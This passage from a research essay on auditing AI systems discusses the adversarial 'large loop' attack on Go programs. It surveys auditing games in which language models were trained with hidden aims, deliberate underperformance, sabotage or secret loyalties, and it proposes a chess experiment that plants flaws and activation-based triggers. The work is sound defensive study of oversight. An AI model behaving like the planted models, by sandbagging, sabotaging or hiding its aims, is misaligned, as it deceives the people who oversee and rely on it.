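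Inspection methods that start from a sample of ordinary positions would have had difficulty revealing the flaw before the attack did, because large loops are so rare. Suppose that one position in 20,000 contains a large loop (an invented figure). A random sample of 17,184 positions, the number Schut and colleagues took from AlphaZero's games, would then have a 42% chance of containing none. Features learned from such a sample would probably not include looped groups.

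Understanding the mechanism would have been more promising. A programmer reading code that counts eyes by moving along a group would ask what happens when the group is a circle, even if they had never seen one in a game. Du suggested looking for a mechanism in Leela Zero that would explain the attack. A reply to Du's post recommends starting with eyes, because the network only needs to count to two and an overcount should make it rate the group as safe with high confidence. Inspection could therefore have exposed the flaw in principle, but only with a much fuller explanation of how the network judges group safety than anyone has published.

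A couple of years before the attack, Wu found part of the problem through ordinary testing, by trying such positions on other programs and seeing that the programs misjudged them. This required an expert who knew that looped groups are unusual, but it didn't require access to activations. Nobody knew, however, that an opponent could reliably produce these positions.

The flaw also lies in the human-only region of Kim's diagram. Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise, though they infer this from the programs' play. Finding the cause of the flaw would therefore be weak evidence that people can audit concepts they lack.

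The original flaw is now too famous for a blind test, but KataGo's successors could still be used for one. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attacks. A newly trained attack then won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Auditors could inspect a newly defended network and record a predicted win rate for the next attack at each amount of search, before anyone trained that attack. Predicting only that the defence will fail isn't informative, because every defence in the study failed.

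### Planted flaws in language models

Planting a flaw avoids the problem of hindsight. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. This also comes closer to Olah's unknown safety problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early game from 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it.

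Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same model to an AI investigator. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether people could recognise models that deliberately underperform on evaluations (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country.

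| Exercise | Auditor | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI investigator | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | 13% of runs, 42% when many runs pool their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | 3–4 people, 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Same team, 80 person-hours | Also retraining on a few examples | 2 of 5 |
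| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, two hours | About 2,100 test conversations per audit | 5 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI investigator | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI investigator | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |

The success rates aren't comparable, because the exercises differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did. Sheshadri and colleagues let the investigator make ten guesses and counted a run as a success if any was right. Taylor and colleagues were stricter. To win, their auditors were required to give every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and every harmless one at most 50%, with evidence that a referee found understandable.

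Chance can also strongly affect the score in a game with only five models. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and all five right about 3% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues' result is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but guessing would often produce Taylor and colleagues' second result.

Interpretability has a mixed record in these exercises. Anthropic says that interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were key to its investigator's success, but the researchers had developed the investigator on the same model. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms. The opposing team had trained harmless quirks into some models, such as overusing double negatives, which made the probes less reliable. The most effective method was retraining on a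 single correct answer, which restored every underperforming model's full ability. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Treutlein and colleagues' audit relied on behaviour alone. The AI agent's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

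In the broadest comparison, by Sheshadri and colleagues, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. In one case, sparse autoencoder features related to regulation helped the investigator discover a model's bias against regulating AI in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, but two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16. In another case, the features gave a relevant clue, programming contests, but the investigator still failed to work out that the model was faking solutions to programming problems.

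No equivalent exercise on a chess or Go network has turned up in the literature. The closest is Pálsson and Björnsson's set of six Stockfish networks, each trained without one particular concept. These networks would make a ready-made auditing game if the auditors didn't know which concept was missing.

The language-model exercises also don't test auditing beyond human skill. People understand flattery, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, so the hard part is finding the behaviour. Researchers need to vary the auditor's knowledge to test what happens when the auditor knows less than the system.

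### An experiment with auditors of different strength

Chess makes this easy because ratings measure how much players know. If auditors rated 1300, 1800 and 2300 examine the same network, the weaker ones represent people facing a system beyond their understanding, while stronger players can still check the answer. The following experiment would use copies of T82, the Leela network from the look-ahead studies, playing without search.

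One flaw could involve a standard rule about endings that experienced players know but many weaker players don't. A king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board normally beat a lone king, but if the bishop can't control the corner square where the pawn would promote, the game is a draw once the defending king reaches that corner. The researchers would train a copy of the network to head for this drawn ending even when another move wins.

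To plant the flaw, they could change the policy's training target. With $\pi_0(m)$ as the original network's probability for move $m$, the new target is

$$t(m) = \frac{\pi_0(m)\,e^{\beta k(m)}}{\sum_{m'} \pi_0(m')\,e^{\beta k(m')}}$$

Here $k(m)$ is 1 if the move leads to the drawn ending and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the flaw. With $\beta = 4$, a move that originally had a probability of 5% gets 74%. In positions where no move leads to that ending, the target equals the original policy. The value head would need to learn the same mistake, because otherwise auditors could find the flaw by comparing the value head with the policy, as they could for most forgotten puzzles.

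The researchers would prepare six copies with different flaws and several harmless copies with a quirk, such as favoring one sound opening. All copies would get the same amount of extra training, so that traces of retraining wouldn't reveal which ones were flawed. The auditors wouldn't see the original network, for the same reason. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining may change a small, readable part of a model, which would make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. Some copies should therefore get their flaw from missing training data, as Pálsson and Björnsson's networks did.

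Within each rating group, researchers would randomly choose which auditors see inside the network. Those auditors would get its activations, the move rankings at each layer, a dictionary of features and tools for patching. The control group could submit the same number of positions but would see only the network's moves. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether auditors succeeded because of interpretability or because they had watched the network play badly. Everyone would get the same training and time. The features would be unlabeled, because a strong player's labels would supply the chess knowledge that researchers are trying to withhold. The existing ratings of BT4's features are averages, so they don't show how much a weak player can understand without such labels.

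### Keeping the engine from the auditors

An auditor with Stockfish could run thousands of positions through both programs and list those where the network's move throws away a win. Even a beginner might then notice that many of the listed positions have bishops and edge pawns. The skill gap between the auditor and the network would no longer matter, because the auditor would have a program stronger than both. Auditors of the most capable systems have no stronger system to use.

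The ban on engines has to cover less obvious ones, such as Leela's own tree search. A language model could also give too much help, since GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated chess rating is well above that of two of the three groups.

The scorer needs the strongest engine available to establish that the planted moves are mistakes and that the network plays correctly in the comparison positions. For chess endings with few pieces, programmers have computed databases that give the exact result.

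### Scoring against the gap

For each copy, the auditor would first state a probability $p$ that it has a planted flaw. The penalty is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a flawed copy and 0 for a harmless one. Stating 90% for a harmless copy gives a penalty of 0.81, while stating 50% always gives 0.25, so auditors can't do well by suspecting every copy.

The auditor would then lose access to the network and estimate, for a set of new positions, how likely it is to go wrong in each. The set would cover all six flaws, so it wouldn't reveal which one this copy has. For the bishop flaw, it would contain positions where the network makes the mistake and lookalikes where the bishop does control the corner, so that entering the ending is correct. With $E$ as the set of real errors and $L$ as the lookalikes, the score is the share of pairs that the auditor puts in the right order:

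$$A = \frac{1}{|E|\,|L|}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{l\in L}\mathbf{1}[p_e > p_l]$$

A tied pair counts as half. If an auditor gives three real errors 90%, 60% and 30%, and two lookalikes 50% and 20%, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the score is 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. So does noticing only that the network rates endings with edge pawns highly, because the lookalikes have edge pawns too. The auditor doesn't have to explain the rule in words.

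Researchers would plot this score against the gap between the network's rating and the auditor's. Both ratings must come from the same pool of players, so the network would first have to play rated games against people under the auditors' conditions. The table shows two possible outcomes with invented scores, assuming the network is rated 2300.

| Auditor's rating | Gap | Moves only | Inside access replaces skill | Inside access requires skill |
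|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1800 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1300 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

If access to a network's internals could replace skill at the game, a player who had never heard of the rule could still learn from the activations where the network goes wrong. That would be good news for audits of systems that know more than their auditors. If using that access required skill, interpretability would mainly help people who already understood the subject. Finding that skill was required wouldn't establish a permanent limit, because the cause could also be poor tools today or too little time for the auditors.

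The experiment would need many more participants than the grandmaster study. Suppose success means a score above 0.8, and inside access raises the success rate from 30% to 60%. By the usual standards, detecting that difference takes about 42 audits in each group, or 252 for three rating levels with two groups each. If every auditor examined all six flawed copies, 42 people could complete the audits, though more would be safer because one person's results aren't independent. Anthropic notes that people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough expert auditors is nearly impossible. Chess has plenty of rated club players to fill at least the two weaker groups.

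Even a very good result would apply only to flaws that some people can describe, since the researchers had to define $k(m)$. To test for flaws that people can't describe, they could use an unreadable feature as the trigger. They would train a copy of the network to play a losing move whenever that feature was strongly active in the original. They wouldn't need to know what the feature means, because they could run the original network to find the affected positions and use a strong engine to confirm the mistakes.

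Nobody could then recognise the trigger by looking at a board, so auditors would submit a detector that reads the copy's activations, but not its final output, and raises an alarm when the trigger is present. For example, they might notice that the last layers demote the leading move whenever one feature is active, and build the detector around that pattern. If the detector worked on new positions, they would have caught a flaw without understanding what triggers it. If auditors failed with these triggers but succeeded with ones people can recognise, equally common and planted in the same way, that would be direct evidence for the pessimistic argument.
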